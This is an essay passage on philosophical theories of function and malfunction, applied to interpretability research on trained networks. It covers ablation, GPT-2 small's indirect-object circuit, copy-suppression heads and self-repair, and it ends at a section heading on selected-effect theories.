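# Malfunction and Function in the Parts of Trained Neural Networks

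## Functions, failures and trained networks

Many philosophers of biology use "function" to mean what a part is there to do, as opposed to what it merely happens to do. The usual example is the heart, which pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Only the pumping is its function, even though doctors find the noise useful.

The same kind of question comes up about artificial neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and image recognisers. Training produces a network's inner workings without engineers writing them out, and researchers then examine the network to try to find out what its parts do. Even if they trace a bad output to one part, whether that part has failed depends on what its function was, if it had one at all.

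### What a theory of function should explain

The philosopher Justin Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, lists three things that a theory of function should make sense of.

A function differs from an accidental effect. Garson's nose helps him breathe and also holds up his glasses, but only breathing is a function of noses. An effect can also be strong and reliable without being a function. Rats will vigorously stimulate themselves if the reward is an electrical pulse to certain dopamine neurons in the midbrain, but Garson doubts that any neuroscientist would call self-stimulation a function of those neurons.

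A theory should also account for how a function can explain why a part exists. Biologists who claim that zebra stripes function to deter biting flies are often explaining why zebras have stripes. This is puzzling, because deterring flies is an effect of having stripes, and an effect cannot bring about its own cause. According to selected-effect theories, the effects of earlier stripes help to explain why zebras have stripes today. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Teleological Explanations* (2025) applies the same reasoning to the heart. Ancestral hearts helped animals survive and reproduce by pumping, not by thumping, so pumping helps to explain why hearts exist now.

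The remaining item on Garson's list is that a part can have a function it cannot perform. If he breaks his arm skiing, the arm keeps its function but temporarily cannot perform it, or not as well. Philosophers call functions "normative" for this reason, a word that misleads newcomers. Garson uses it to mean only that something like malfunction is possible, and it "has nothing to do with values or ethics". A tapeworm's hooks can malfunction in this sense whether or not anyone values the tapeworm.

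Even this thin idea of function involves more than expectation. Röhl and Jansen (2014), in *Why functions are not special dispositions*, consider the proposal that a part's function is just what we can rationally expect of it. They reply that we also expect a dropped stone to fall, but nobody thinks this gives the stone a function. Allowing for malfunction is also harder than it looks. Causal-role theories identify a part's function with what it now contributes to some capacity of the larger system, so they have trouble explaining how a broken arm, which contributes very little, still has a function.

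According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996), the three requirements have become canonical in the debate, though they are not universally accepted or strictly necessary for an adequate theory. The disputed requirement concerns malfunction. The encyclopedia reports that Paul Davies and Arno Wouters deny that malfunction matters much to what biologists are doing when they attribute functions. Ema Sullivan-Bissett replies that it remains essential for philosophers who want to explain minds and language in natural terms, even if working biologists can do without it. Someone diagnosing a faulty network, like a doctor, already assumes that parts can malfunction, and so needs an account of function that allows for it.

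Scientists also use "function" more loosely. In a later paper, Garson follows Karen Neander in distinguishing "proper" functions, which a part can fail to perform, from "minimal" ones, which are whatever a structure makes possible or brings about. In the minimal sense, climate change is a function of deforestation. Nothing can malfunction in this sense, because whatever a thing does is its function.

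### Four situations

Even when everyone agrees on what a part is for, "it went wrong" can mean quite different things. Household examples are enough to distinguish four situations.

- The part works. A fridge keeps the milk cold.
- The part is broken. Garson's arm cannot lift the shopping after the skiing accident, because of the state of the arm.
- The part is sound but the conditions are wrong. A car in good repair will not start, because the fuel tank is empty.
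- The part works and the result is unwelcome. A front-door lock keeps out the owner, who has left her keys at the office.

Only the broken arm is a malfunction. To malfunction, a part must have a function and fail to perform it, under suitable conditions, because of its own state. The car meets most of these requirements, but nothing in its engine needs repair. The lock does not fail at all, since a new lock of the same type would also keep the owner out.

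In practice, it can be hard to tell a broken part from a working part in the wrong conditions. Röhl and Jansen point out that a heart can pump only in a living body with arteries, veins and enough blood. Biologists rarely state such conditions, because anyone who knows physiology takes them for granted and a full list could go on forever. There is no such shared background for neural networks, so any claim that an input was or was not a fair test of a part needs an argument.

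Inactivity is also a poor guide to malfunction. A safety mechanism has its function even if the emergency never comes, so a part that has never been active may still be in working order. Damage, however, can be so severe that it is doubtful whether a part still has its function. Röhl and Jansen discuss the view of the philosophers of technology Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas, who appeal to maintenance and repair in such cases. On this view, a broken device is malfunctioning if somebody could repair it, and has lost its function if nobody could.

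Harm alone does not settle whether a part has failed, although unwelcome results are the cases people most easily mistake for breakage. Garson discusses an antibody, an immune protein whose evolved function is to attack foreign particles. During a person's lifetime, selection among antibodies might favour one because it attacks healthy tissue. On Garson's theory, that antibody has acquired attacking healthy tissue as a second function, which conflicts with the evolved one. By the standard of the newer function, it is working when it makes the person ill. Fagerberg, a critic of the theory, takes such conflicts as a reason to reject it, while Garson regards them as an interesting consequence.

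### How training produces a network

Locks and fridges have functions because somebody designed them for a purpose, whereas hearts had no designer. Trained networks fall between the two cases. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training process, but the network learns its capabilities. Developers almost never understand the resulting mechanisms.

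A network is a large collection of numbers, called weights, together with a fixed procedure for combining them with an input, such as an image or a sentence, that has been converted to numbers. A typical unit (or neuron) multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple rule to the total, for instance keeping a positive total and replacing a negative one with zero. The result is the unit's activation. Units are arranged in layers, each feeding the next, and the last layer produces the output. The activations change from one input to the next, while the weights stay the same.

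Training begins with weights that are more or less random, so the early outputs are useless. To improve them, developers need a number, called the loss, that measures how bad an output is. A language model learns largely by predicting the next word (strictly the next token, which may be a piece of a word), and its usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the word that came next. The loss is about 0.69 if that probability was one half, and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred.

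The training program then works out the gradient for each weight, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. It moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small number that sets the size of the step. Take a toy network with one weight, whose output is the weight times the input. The weight is 2, the input is 3 and the correct answer is 9. The output is 6, so the loss, taken as the square of the error, is 9. The gradient is 2 × (6 − 9) × 3, or −18, so raising the weight would lower the loss. With a learning rate of 0.01, the new weight is 2 − 0.01 × (−18), or 2.18. The output rises to 6.54 and the loss falls to about 6.05. Real training repeatedly applies refinements of this step to billions of weights at once, using batches of examples, and nobody decides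 what a particular weight should do.

Next-word prediction supplies a correct answer for every example. Where developers can only judge an output once they have seen it, they use reinforcement learning. The network produces several outputs by sampling, that is, by drawing at random according to its own probabilities, and a program gives each one a score, the reward. In the simplest version, the update for each output is

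change in weight = learning rate × (reward − average reward) × gradient of the output's log-probability

Suppose a model samples eight answers to a sum, and the two correct ones earn a reward of 1 while the rest earn 0. Subtracting the average reward of 0.25 gives the correct answers a multiplier of 0.75, which makes them more likely next time, and the wrong ones a multiplier of −0.25, which makes them less likely. Garson gives a similar description of trial-and-error learning in animals. An animal runs, jumps and pulls a lever, but only pulling the lever brings food, so it becomes more frequent than the other behaviors.

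Both kinds of training adjust the weights only according to the training objective, which is the quantity the program computes, whatever else the developers may have intended. A rewarded answer gets the same multiplier whether it came from a lucky guess or sound arithmetic.

Developers normally freeze a network's weights when training ends. A chatbot can refer back to something a user wrote an hour ago because the earlier text is part of its input, and the conversation does not change its weights. So a frozen network does not wear out as an arm or an engine does. If one of its parts is in a bad state, either training left it that way or somebody altered or miscopied the weights afterwards.

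### Components and ablation

A component is any identifiable part of a trained network to which somebody ascribes a job. It may be a single unit, an attention head (a part of the networks used for language that carries information from one position in a text to another), or a circuit (a subset of components and connections that together carry out a task).

The field of mechanistic interpretability studies such parts and, according to Sharkey and colleagues, "aims to describe the function of different network components". Researchers can reverse-engineer a network by breaking it into pieces, forming a hypothesis about what each piece does and testing it. They can also start with a concept that the network might be using and look for the pieces that correspond to it.

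A trained network is usually harder than a body to divide into parts with distinct functions. Single units often respond to several unrelated features, a property called polysemanticity, and attention heads show the same mixture. Even when a part's function is clear, it may not be one that a person would have thought of. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small network that learned to add numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, as hours do on a clock. People can do this with simple carrying, but the network used a method based on the Fourier transform, which breaks signals into waves. Its investigators recognised the method only in retrospect.

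A common test of such hypotheses is ablation. Researchers run the network on an input, then run it again with one component's activity set to zero or replaced with its average over many other inputs, and compare the outputs. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 as the next word after "The capital of France is", and 0.3 when one head is ablated, then that head was contributing to the answer. Many researchers prefer the average to zero because a component's activity may never be zero in normal use, and setting it to zero can disturb later layers in ways that have little to do with the component's function.

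Suppose a language model gives the wrong year when answering a question about a document, but gives the right year when researchers ablate one attention head. The head helped to produce the error, but it may not be broken. Its weights may be in a bad state, so that it fails at its job. It may be sound but unable to do its job on that kind of document. It may be working as training shaped it to, by copying years from the text, and have produced an unwanted result because the year in the document was wrong. Or it may have correctly passed on a year that another component had already garbled. Ablation would give the same result in all four cases, so it can't show which one occurred. The same question arises for any component that helps to produce a bad output.

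## Why causal-role theories struggle with malfunction

On causal-role theories, a part's function is what it currently contributes to a system, provided that the contribution helps explain something the whole system can do. These theories fit existing interpretability methods, because ablation measures what a component currently contributes to a network's output. They have trouble accounting for a part that has a function but cannot perform it.

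### Cummins's definition

The best-known causal-role theory comes from the philosopher Robert Cummins. In *Functional Analysis*, Cummins (1975) objected to an assumption he found in almost every earlier account, that scientists cite a part's function to explain why the part is there. Some single-celled organisms have a contractile vacuole, which expels excess water and keeps them from bursting in fresh water. Marine species have the vacuole too, although their problem is losing water. Cummins concluded that what the vacuole does cannot explain why it is there, but does explain how a freshwater organism avoids bursting.

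For Cummins, functions explain what a system can do. A factory can build a complicated product because each worker or machine on the assembly line can do one simpler task, and the tasks are organised in the right order. A worker can do many other things, but his function on the line is the task that helps explain the line's output.

The definition generalises this. Let s be a system that can do something, ψ, and let A be an analysis of how it does so. The function of a part x in s is to φ, relative to A, if and only if:

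1. x is capable of φ-ing in s;
2. the analysis A appropriately and adequately accounts for s's capacity to ψ, partly by appealing to x's capacity to φ in s.

The standard analysis of the circulatory system's capacity to transport oxygen and waste appeals to the heart's capacity to pump, so the heart's function is to pump. This doesn't depend on whether pumping helps the animal survive. Cummins says that if flying stopped helping pigeons to maintain their species, a function of their wings would still be to enable them to fly.

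On this definition, a part has a function only relative to an analysis. Somebody could analyse how the circulatory system makes its throbbing sound, and relative to that analysis the heart would be a noise-maker. Cummins thinks it is strained to talk of functions here, because the analysis explains a sound by appeal to other sounds. He thinks an analysis is more worthwhile when the parts' capacities are simpler than the system's and different in kind from it, and when the explanation depends heavily on how the parts are organised. He admits that this is a matter of degree.

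The difficulty with malfunction comes from the first clause of Cummins's definition, which requires a part to be capable of performing its function, even if it is not performing it at the moment. Cummins allows that people who have a designer's intention in mind might still properly say that a safety device's function is to prevent accidents, even if it is unable to prevent them. He sets this usage aside because brains, organisms and societies have no designers, or none whose intentions a scientific theory should rely on.

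### The argument, and two hearts

The case against causal-role theories needs only a few steps.

1. A part has the function of φ-ing only if it is capable of φ-ing.
2. A broken part is not capable of φ-ing.
3. So a broken part does not have the function of φ-ing.
4. A part malfunctions only if it fails at a function it has.
5. So a broken part does not malfunction.

Step 1 is Cummins's first clause, and steps 2 and 4 only spell out what people ordinarily mean by "broken" and "malfunction". In *Dispositionalism and Dysfunction*, Conley (2023) thinks that the argument fails, but reports that nearly all philosophers accept it and that many no longer bother to restate it.

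Surgeons stop a sound heart for some operations and restart it afterwards. The stopped heart keeps its function because it would still pump in some circumstances. A heart whose muscle has died has lost that capacity, so by the first clause it no longer has the function of pumping, just as a liver doesn't. The second clause is not met either, because a body without circulation has no capacity to transport oxygen, and so there is no such capacity to analyse.

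Causal-role theories also struggle with a heart that can pump, but only weakly. Suppose healthy hearts pump five litres of blood a minute at rest and this one pumps three. If its function is to pump blood, it performs that function. If its function is to pump five litres a minute, it cannot do so, and on these theories it therefore lacks the function. Either way, the theories do not count it as malfunctioning. Considering the whole body does not help, because a body with this heart cannot do everything a healthy body can. An accurate analysis of this patient's circulation would explain how it keeps her alive while she sits in a chair, and the heart's role in that is to pump three litres a minute, which it does.

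The weak heart matters because most faults are partial. In *Biological functions and dysfunctions*, Hundertmark and van den Bos (2024) argue that an advantage of their theory is that it can explain why dysfunction comes in degrees. Their theory sets its standard by the dispositions that selection favoured.

### What Millikan and Neander conclude

Ruth Millikan, whose own theory defines a part's function by its history, used the argument against every theory that defines function by the part's current dispositions. In a 1989 passage that Conley quotes, she wrote that a diseased heart may be unable to pump, although it is "clearly its function, its biological purpose, to pump". *Malfunction defended* (Sullivan-Bissett 2016) collects several similar statements. Millikan called the inability to ground malfunction "a crippling defect" of such definitions, and thought it obvious that members of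 a category like "heart" can always be diseased, malformed or injured.

Adding requirements to Cummins's definition does not avoid the argument. John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter, for example, count only contributions to survival and reproduction as functions. A dead heart contributes to neither, so it still has no function that it fails to perform.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation*, Karen Neander argued that a heart may lack the parts it needs for pumping because of a congenital disease, yet researchers still classify it as a heart. If they classify hearts by function, as she believed, this cannot be function in Cummins's sense, because the malformed heart has never had such a function.

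A causal-role theorist can reply that both philosophers assume that a thing can have a function it cannot perform, which is what they need to prove. Their argument is only as strong as our confidence that doctors and biologists are speaking literally when they call a dead heart a failed pump.

Millikan does not think that the argument refutes Cummins. Millikan (2021), in *Biofunctions*, describes his notion as legitimate and useful for explaining how a system works, while hers concerns what a part's ancestors did that helped the lineage survive. She thinks Cummins may have been wrong to deny that a trait's effects help explain its presence, but that his definition does not depend on that denial. She also regards arguments over the one correct analysis of "function" as "quite pointless". Her objection is that Cummins's notion alone cannot account for malfunction. In the water cycle, for example,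 the function of cumulus clouds is to produce rain, but the cycle cannot malfunction.

### Judging a part by others of its type

Some philosophers make room for malfunction by dropping the requirement that each individual part be able to perform its function. They distinguish a type, such as the human heart, from its tokens, the individual hearts. On Gualtiero Piccinini's account, as Conley describes it, a token can have a function either by making the relevant contribution itself or by standing in the right relation to other tokens of its type that do. A dead heart then has the function of pumping because working hearts pump. Christopher Boorse also appeals to what is typical, but he denies that opening cans is the function of a broken can opener, though he allows that it may be its typical or intended function.

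Piccinini's proposal allows for malfunction, but it drops the first clause, and functions then lose the explanatory role they had for Cummins. A physiologist who says that a working heart has the function of pumping helps to explain how that person's blood circulates, but saying the same of a dead heart doesn't explain anything its owner can do.

The proposal also needs a way to classify a dead heart with working ones without relying on what it does. Ron Amundson and George Lauder point out that physiologists commonly classify parts by homology, meaning similarity that comes from common ancestry, as between a human arm and a bat's wing. An anatomist can recognise a malformed heart by its structure, whether or not it has ever pumped. This answers Neander's claim about classification, but it does not provide a standard of performance. An arm is homologous to a bat's wing, yet it is not malfunctioning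 when it cannot be used to fly. Concluding that the malformed heart ought to pump requires the further premise that other hearts do.

The standard for judging a part broken therefore comes from the other members of its type, not from the part itself. Once someone has chosen which group to compare, the standard doesn't depend on anyone's interests, but whether differing from the group counts as malfunctioning is a further question. In a trained network, it is hard even to find a comparison group. Every copy of a frozen model has the same weights, so if training left an attention head in a bad state, the head is in that state in every copy. Comparing copies would only reveal copying errors.

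### Judging a part by what an investigator wants explained

Conley keeps Cummins's first clause and argues that the word "capable" is ambiguous. A doctor can correctly call the same heart failing, because it can't pump efficiently without medication, exercise or surgery, and curable, because it can pump efficiently with them. The argument against causal-role theories works only if having a function requires a part to be capable in the same conditions in which malfunctioning requires it to be incapable.

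Conley's model distinguishes a capacity's triggering conditions, which bring it into action, from its basis conditions, which a thing must meet to have the capacity at all. The same condition can play either role. An engineer may say that a rocket with an empty tank is capable of launching, since the crew need only fill the tank and press a button. But when a villain runs towards the button, the engineer's supervisor is relieved that the rocket is incapable of launching. The engineer treats fuel as a trigger, and the supervisor treats it as part of the basis.

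Conley groups capacities that have the same result and the same full list of conditions, and differ only in which conditions count as triggers. He treats one capacity in the group as privileged, such as pumping efficiently in normal circumstances. A part malfunctions if it has the function but needs triggers beyond those of the privileged capacity. A healthy heart pumps efficiently when it receives blood and nerve signals, but a failing heart also needs somebody to restore the right ratio between its strength and the blood pressure.

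This handles the weak heart well. It may handle the dead one too, because Conley does not require that anyone could in practice bring about the missing condition. But it is then hard to say why a stone is not a malfunctioning heart, since a stone would also pump if it had muscle, valves and a nerve supply. Conley recognises the danger that practically anything could count as dysfunctional. He replies that the list of conditions and the privileged capacity are inputs to the model, which must come from a fuller theory of function. He mentions statistics, evolutionary history, designers' intentions and human attitudes as possible sources, but does not choose among them.

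If nobody adds such a theory, the investigator must choose, and Conley accepts that the choice would then be merely pragmatic. This is close to Cummins's view of functions in general. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that researchers' interests determine which capacities to explain, and that no effect of a part is its genuine function in an absolute sense. The weak heart is failing relative to a doctor's interest in explaining how people climb stairs, but working relative to a physiologist's interest in explaining how this patient survives at rest.

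Some philosophers, including Carl Craver and Paul Davies, limit the investigator's freedom by requiring that an analysis describe a mechanism with organised levels. Davies uses this requirement to deny that vibrating the breastbone is a function of the heartbeat, since the vibration contributes to no larger capacity of the body. The requirement rules out some spurious functions, but it does not determine how much blood a heart should pump.

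Millikan uses a washing machine to show how much an investigator must decide when applying Cummins's analysis. The circuit diagram that comes with the machine represents how its makers intended it to work, and an actual machine may work differently. To analyse the actual machine, the investigator must first choose an output, since it rattles the dishes in the cupboard as well as cleaning clothes. They must then decide which conditions and inputs to allow. Pouring in hot water from a bucket, for example, was normal for a washer of the 1920s but isn't for a modern one. They must also decide which changes to treat as damage and which as ordinary changes of state. They can't use the design to settle these choices, because Cummins's notion of function makes no reference to design, and Millikan holds that the machine by itself doesn't settle them either.

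Once an investigator has made these choices, whether a part meets the standard is a matter of fact. The doctor and the physiologist can agree that the heart pumps three litres a minute and that healthy hearts pump five. They disagree about which figure to judge it by, and examining the heart would not settle that. Researchers could disagree in the same way about an attention head that copies a wrong year out of a document. One who wants to explain the model's accurate answers may call the head faulty, while another who wants to explain how the model quotes documents may say it is working normally.

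### Doing without malfunction

Cummins accepts the argument's conclusion that a part loses its function when it loses the capacity. Davies goes further and argues that natural traits cannot malfunction, whichever theory of function is used. In his view, people call a heart defective because experience of similar hearts has led them to expect it to pump, so the standard comes entirely from the person making the judgement.

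Conley objects that scientists use malfunction to explain things. A patient tires on the stairs because her heart is failing. Geneticists disable a gene to find out what it does. A backup system has the function of taking over when the main system fails, which presupposes that the main system can fail.

A theorist can describe most of these examples without the concept of malfunction. The patient tires because too little blood reaches her muscles, whether or not anyone calls that a failure, and a backup generator starts when the voltage drops, whatever the reason.

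Another of Conley's examples is harder to redescribe. Neither a canary's broken wing nor an ostrich's wing contributes to flight, and a causal-role theorist who rejects malfunction has no further way to distinguish them, though a vet would treat only the canary. The theorist can add that other canaries fly, or that this one used to, but both additions rely on a standard outside the wing's present causal role.

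How serious this loss is depends on what the theory is for. Sullivan-Bissett points out that philosophers who want a naturalistic account of the mind often explain false representation as a kind of malfunction, so they need the notion. Someone who only wants to predict a network's outputs may be able to do without it. But suppose she finds two idle attention heads. Training equipped the first for a task, and a later corruption of the weights disabled it. The second never did anything. Restoring the original weights would help only the first, yet the two heads have the same causal role now.

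## What ablation and circuit analysis can say about failure

Researchers who use ablation mostly report causal-role functions in Cummins's sense, which do not by themselves provide a standard for failure. In practice the standard comes from the task, because researchers choose tasks with right and wrong answers. The best-known example is a small grammatical task in an early language model.

### The indirect-object circuit

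Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with twelve layers of twelve attention heads. They gave it unfinished sentences, such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", and tested whether it continued with "Mary", the indirect object, or "John", the subject. They generated the sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

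A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Wang and colleagues compared the logits of the two names across 100,000 sentences. The indirect object scored higher 99.3% of the time, and the average gap was 3.56. A gap of that size makes one name about 35 times as probable as the other.

To find the heads responsible, they replaced a head's activity with its activity on a matching sentence that contained three different names, and measured how much the gap changed. They worked back from the output and found a circuit of 26 heads. An attention head "attends" to some earlier words by giving them more weight than others. Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has already occurred. S-inhibition heads (the S stands for "subject") use this signal to reduce the attention that later heads give to "John". Those later heads, the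 name movers, then usually attend to "Mary" and copy that name into the prediction.

Wang and colleagues then tested the circuit on its own by replacing the activity of every other head with its average over the three-name sentences. The circuit kept 87% of the original gap.

### The task supplies the standard

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, explain that researchers who set up such a task choose a range of prompts, a labelling rule that fixes the correct answer to each, and a measure of success. Here the rule is that the correct answer is the name that is not the subject of the last clause. This rule does not come from GPT-2 small or from its training, which would have counted whatever word came next in the text as correct, including "the" or "his" if John gave a drink to the barman or his sister.

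The measured failure rate also depends on how success is scored. Wang and colleagues compared only the two names and ignored every other continuation, although GPT-2 small gave the indirect object an average probability of only 49%. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) let the model write freely and counted a success only if its first word was the right name. It succeeded on 79.7% of their 300 prompts. They describe this as within the range that Wang and colleagues reported, but the two studies measured different things. They also used different prompts, so the scoring rule may not explain the whole difference in results.

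Wang and colleagues also used their knowledge of the circuit to design harder prompts. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, so that both names occurred twice. The model then preferred the subject's name 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on ordinary prompts. When the inserted sentence repeated the subject's name instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the extra text alone did not cause the errors. The labelling rule still counts "Mary" as correct, but a method that looks for the unrepeated name can no longer find one. The heads that detect repetition may be working as they do on every other prompt. Wang and colleagues do not fully understand what happens inside the model in these cases, but the model can fail at the task without any of its heads being in a bad state.

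Neuroscientists who switch brain circuits on and off also have to choose a standard for malfunction. Mace (2025), in *Function Ascription Practices in Circuit Interventions*, uses a causal-role account on which a part is dysfunctional if it fails to perform the relevant role. The relevant role depends partly on what the researchers want to explain. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) treat what counts as success or failure as a question about what the whole system does, separate from how its parts do it. They think interpretability research has paid relatively little attention to such questions.

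### Circuits that reproduce successes but not errors

A circuit can account for a model's right answers without accounting for its wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues tested for this by using the labelling rule to sort prompts into those the model gets right and those it gets wrong. They then compared the circuit's answers with the model's in each group:

correct agreement = share of the model's right answers that the circuit also gives

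error agreement = share of the model's wrong answers that the circuit also gives

A single overall figure would hide the difference because errors are rare. When choosing between the two names, GPT-2 small got 884 of 100,000 test prompts wrong. A circuit that always gave the right name would match the model on more than 99% of prompts without reproducing any of the model's errors.

Zhang and colleagues tested Wang's circuit and circuits found by three automated methods. Under mean ablation, the circuits reproduced between 97.3% and 99.5% of the model's right answers but only between 11.4% and 41.7% of its errors. Wang's circuit reproduced 15.2% of the errors and, since there were only two names to choose from, gave the right name on the other 84.8%. The circuit is therefore slightly more accurate at the task than the model it is meant to explain.

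The automated methods are designed to find a circuit that matches the model's whole output, including when the model is wrong. The rarity of errors explains only part of the gap between correct agreement and error agreement. When Zhang and colleagues gave errors half of the total weight in one method's search, error agreement rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but correct agreement fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. They also tested Gemma, a newer language model, on multiple-choice science questions, where it erred on 38% of the examples the method used. A circuit with 1% of the model's connections reproduced 80.3% of its right answers and 54.4% of its wrong ones.

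Another possible explanation is that errors tend to be close decisions, which any small disturbance could reverse. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared errors with correct answers that were equally close. Wang's circuit reproduced 94.9% of those correct answers and 14.8% of the errors. On the science questions, closeness did explain some of the gap.

The size of the gap also depends on the ablation method. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the omitted activity with activity from a single three-name sentence, instead of an average, Wang's circuit reproduced 40.6% of the errors and 91.2% of the right answers. The gap does not appear on every task. On a task of completing code documentation, one circuit found by an automated method reproduced 69.4% of the errors and 65.6% of the right answers.

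Zhang and colleagues searched for heads missing from Wang's circuit that would help it reproduce errors, while penalising any loss of correct agreement. The search added 63 combinations of head and sentence position. On 26,000 new prompts, error agreement rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while correct agreement fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. Similar random additions raised error agreement to at most 41%, and biasing the original circuit towards the subject's name, with the same loss of right answers, raised it to 20%. The improvement therefore came from restoring computations that produce these particular errors, not merely from making the circuit less accurate.

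The added heads were outside the published circuit, but they contribute to the errors largely by working through the heads in it. One of the paper's examples is "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", which the model wrongly completes with "Courtney". The added heads bring in information about the object, here a bone, which alters the signal from the S-inhibition heads. The name movers then attend more to "Courtney" and copy it.

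Zhang and colleagues tested this route on the 137 errors that the larger circuit newly reproduced. Putting only the altered inhibition signal into the original circuit produced the wrong name on 120 of them. In the larger circuit, replacing the information about the object with information from the word "snack" restored the right name on 107. When they held the S-inhibition heads' output fixed during this replacement, 68 of those corrections disappeared.

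This analysis traces the error through several parts without showing which of them failed, if any did. The name movers copied the name they were attending to, as they always do. The S-inhibition heads responded to an unusual input. The added heads passed on information about the object, which may be useful in other kinds of text. To say that one of these parts failed, a researcher would need to know what each was supposed to do with these inputs, but the labelling rule covers only the final answer.

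### Heads that lower the right answer's score

Two heads in Wang's circuit seem to work against it. Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers because they attend to a name and lower its logit. Ablating them raises the right answer's score. On this task, they look like name movers that came out of training backwards, but Wang and colleagues suggested that they might help the model hedge its predictions.

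In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues examined one of these heads, 10.7 (layer 10, head 7), on a large sample of web text from an open replica of GPT-2's training data. They found that the head lowers the probability of words that earlier layers predict by copying from the text. For example, given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love", which is already in the phrase. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

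To measure how much of the head's work this accounts for, McDougall and colleagues removed everything from its direct effect on the output except copy suppression. They then measured how far the model's output probabilities moved, using KL divergence, a quantity that is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical:

effect explained = 1 − (movement with only copy suppression left ÷ movement with the whole effect removed)

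The result was 76.9%, so with only copy suppression left, the output moved less than a quarter as far as it did with the whole effect removed. Ablating the head also raised the model's average loss on this text, so the head helps on average. Head 10.7 makes the model less overconfident in its predictions, which may be one of its benefits, since most attention heads in GPT-2 small make the model more overconfident.

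The indirect-object task doesn't show this benefit because the right answer in every prompt Wang and colleagues built is a name that has already appeared, so suppressing a copied word always lowers the score. In ordinary text, repeating an earlier word is often a mistake, so the same suppression by head 10.7 improves the average score.

Even on ordinary text, the head makes the prediction worse almost as often as it improves it. McDougall and colleagues found that most heads in the last three layers make the prediction worse on more than a quarter of words, and two do so on most words, although their average effect is beneficial. If lowering the right answer's score once counted as a malfunction, most late heads in GPT-2 small would malfunction often.

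### Self-repair

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the heads that supply the answer, the gap between the two names' logits shrank by only 5% because other heads took over. They had expected the model to fail, since the name movers seem to be the most important heads in the circuit. The team called eight of the replacement heads backup name movers, and interpretability researchers call the general phenomenon self-repair.

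McDougall and colleagues identified two mechanisms of self-repair. Negative heads such as 10.7 suppress a name because the name movers are predicting it. When the name movers stop, the negative heads have less to suppress, so they lower the right answer's score by less. This accounts for 39% of the self-repair on this task. Backup heads attend less to a name when the name movers are copying it. When researchers ablate the name movers, the backup heads attend to the name more and copy it themselves.

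Because of self-repair, the effect of an ablation depends on how the rest of the network responds, as well as on the ablated part. A small effect does not show that the part was idle, and a network could contain a broken part whose failure hardly changes the output. Interventions in animal brains can also make a part look more necessary than it is. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on zebra finches in which suddenly silencing one brain region disrupted singing at once, but permanent damage to the same region caused only a temporary deficit. The sudden silencing had disturbed other circuits downstream.

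It is also unclear whether backing up is these heads' function. Wang and colleagues found that a simpler circuit, without the backup or negative heads, matched GPT-2 small's average performance about as well as the full circuit did, so an analysis of how the model normally completes the sentences barely needs the backup heads. They do matter to an analysis of how the model copes with damage. On a causal-role theory, their function therefore depends on which of these capacities the researcher wants to explain.

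Wang and colleagues suggest that the backup heads result from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network's activity during training so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. If so, the heads that compensate for missing parts would have been useful during training. The negative heads' share of self-repair can be explained without dropout, because it follows from copy suppression. It may be a side effect rather than their function, like the noise a heart makes.

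### What causal evidence can settle

Ablation is particularly good at ruling out suspected causes of failure. Moghadasi and Ghaderi traced most of the failures in their test of GPT-2 small to prompts containing one word. The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which somebody handed over "the keys", and on 19 of the other 255. The two then used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The feature most strongly associated with failure had an automatically generated label about cryptographic keys.

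When Moghadasi and Ghaderi removed the feature, accuracy on these prompts fell from 6.7% to 4.4%. This rules out the simplest explanation, that the feature alone makes the model lose track of the names by mixing up house keys and encryption keys. As they point out, removing a single feature at one layer does not rule out an earlier cause or several features acting together. When they repeated the analysis on four newly generated sets of prompts, "the keys" still caused trouble, but other features ranked highest each time. The suspicion that the feature mixed up the two kinds of key also came from its label. If it responds to the word "keys" in any sense, it was working normally.

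When ablation changes the output, it shows that the part matters, but not what the part does. Hu and colleagues call this the difference between causal relevance and causal role. In an example from Mace, researchers made mice freeze in fear by activating cells in the dentate gyrus, a brain region involved in memory, and concluded that the cells stored a memory. Mace counts at least six possible functions that fit the results, including that the cells only index a memory stored elsewhere. To choose between such explanations, researchers need interventions for which the explanations predict different results. McDougall and colleagues used one when they removed everything but copy suppression from head 10.7.

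Causal evidence can establish a part's role in some detail, along with the inputs on which it helps or harms, but it can't determine which of those effects the part is there to produce. McDougall and colleagues know a great deal about what head 10.7 does, but they say they don't know why it formed and that its original use may differ from its present one. The head may have formed to restrain overconfidence, or to correct crude copying by earlier heads. They propose examining copies of the model saved during training to see whether negative heads appear at the same time as the copying they suppress. This would extend the causal evidence to include the head's history as well as its present effects.

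## How selection history lets a part fail at its function

On selected-effect theories, a part's function is the past effect that explains why selection kept or copied parts of its type rather than their rivals, as pumping does for hearts. Researchers lack this history for head 10.7 of GPT-2 small.

### Function as a past effect

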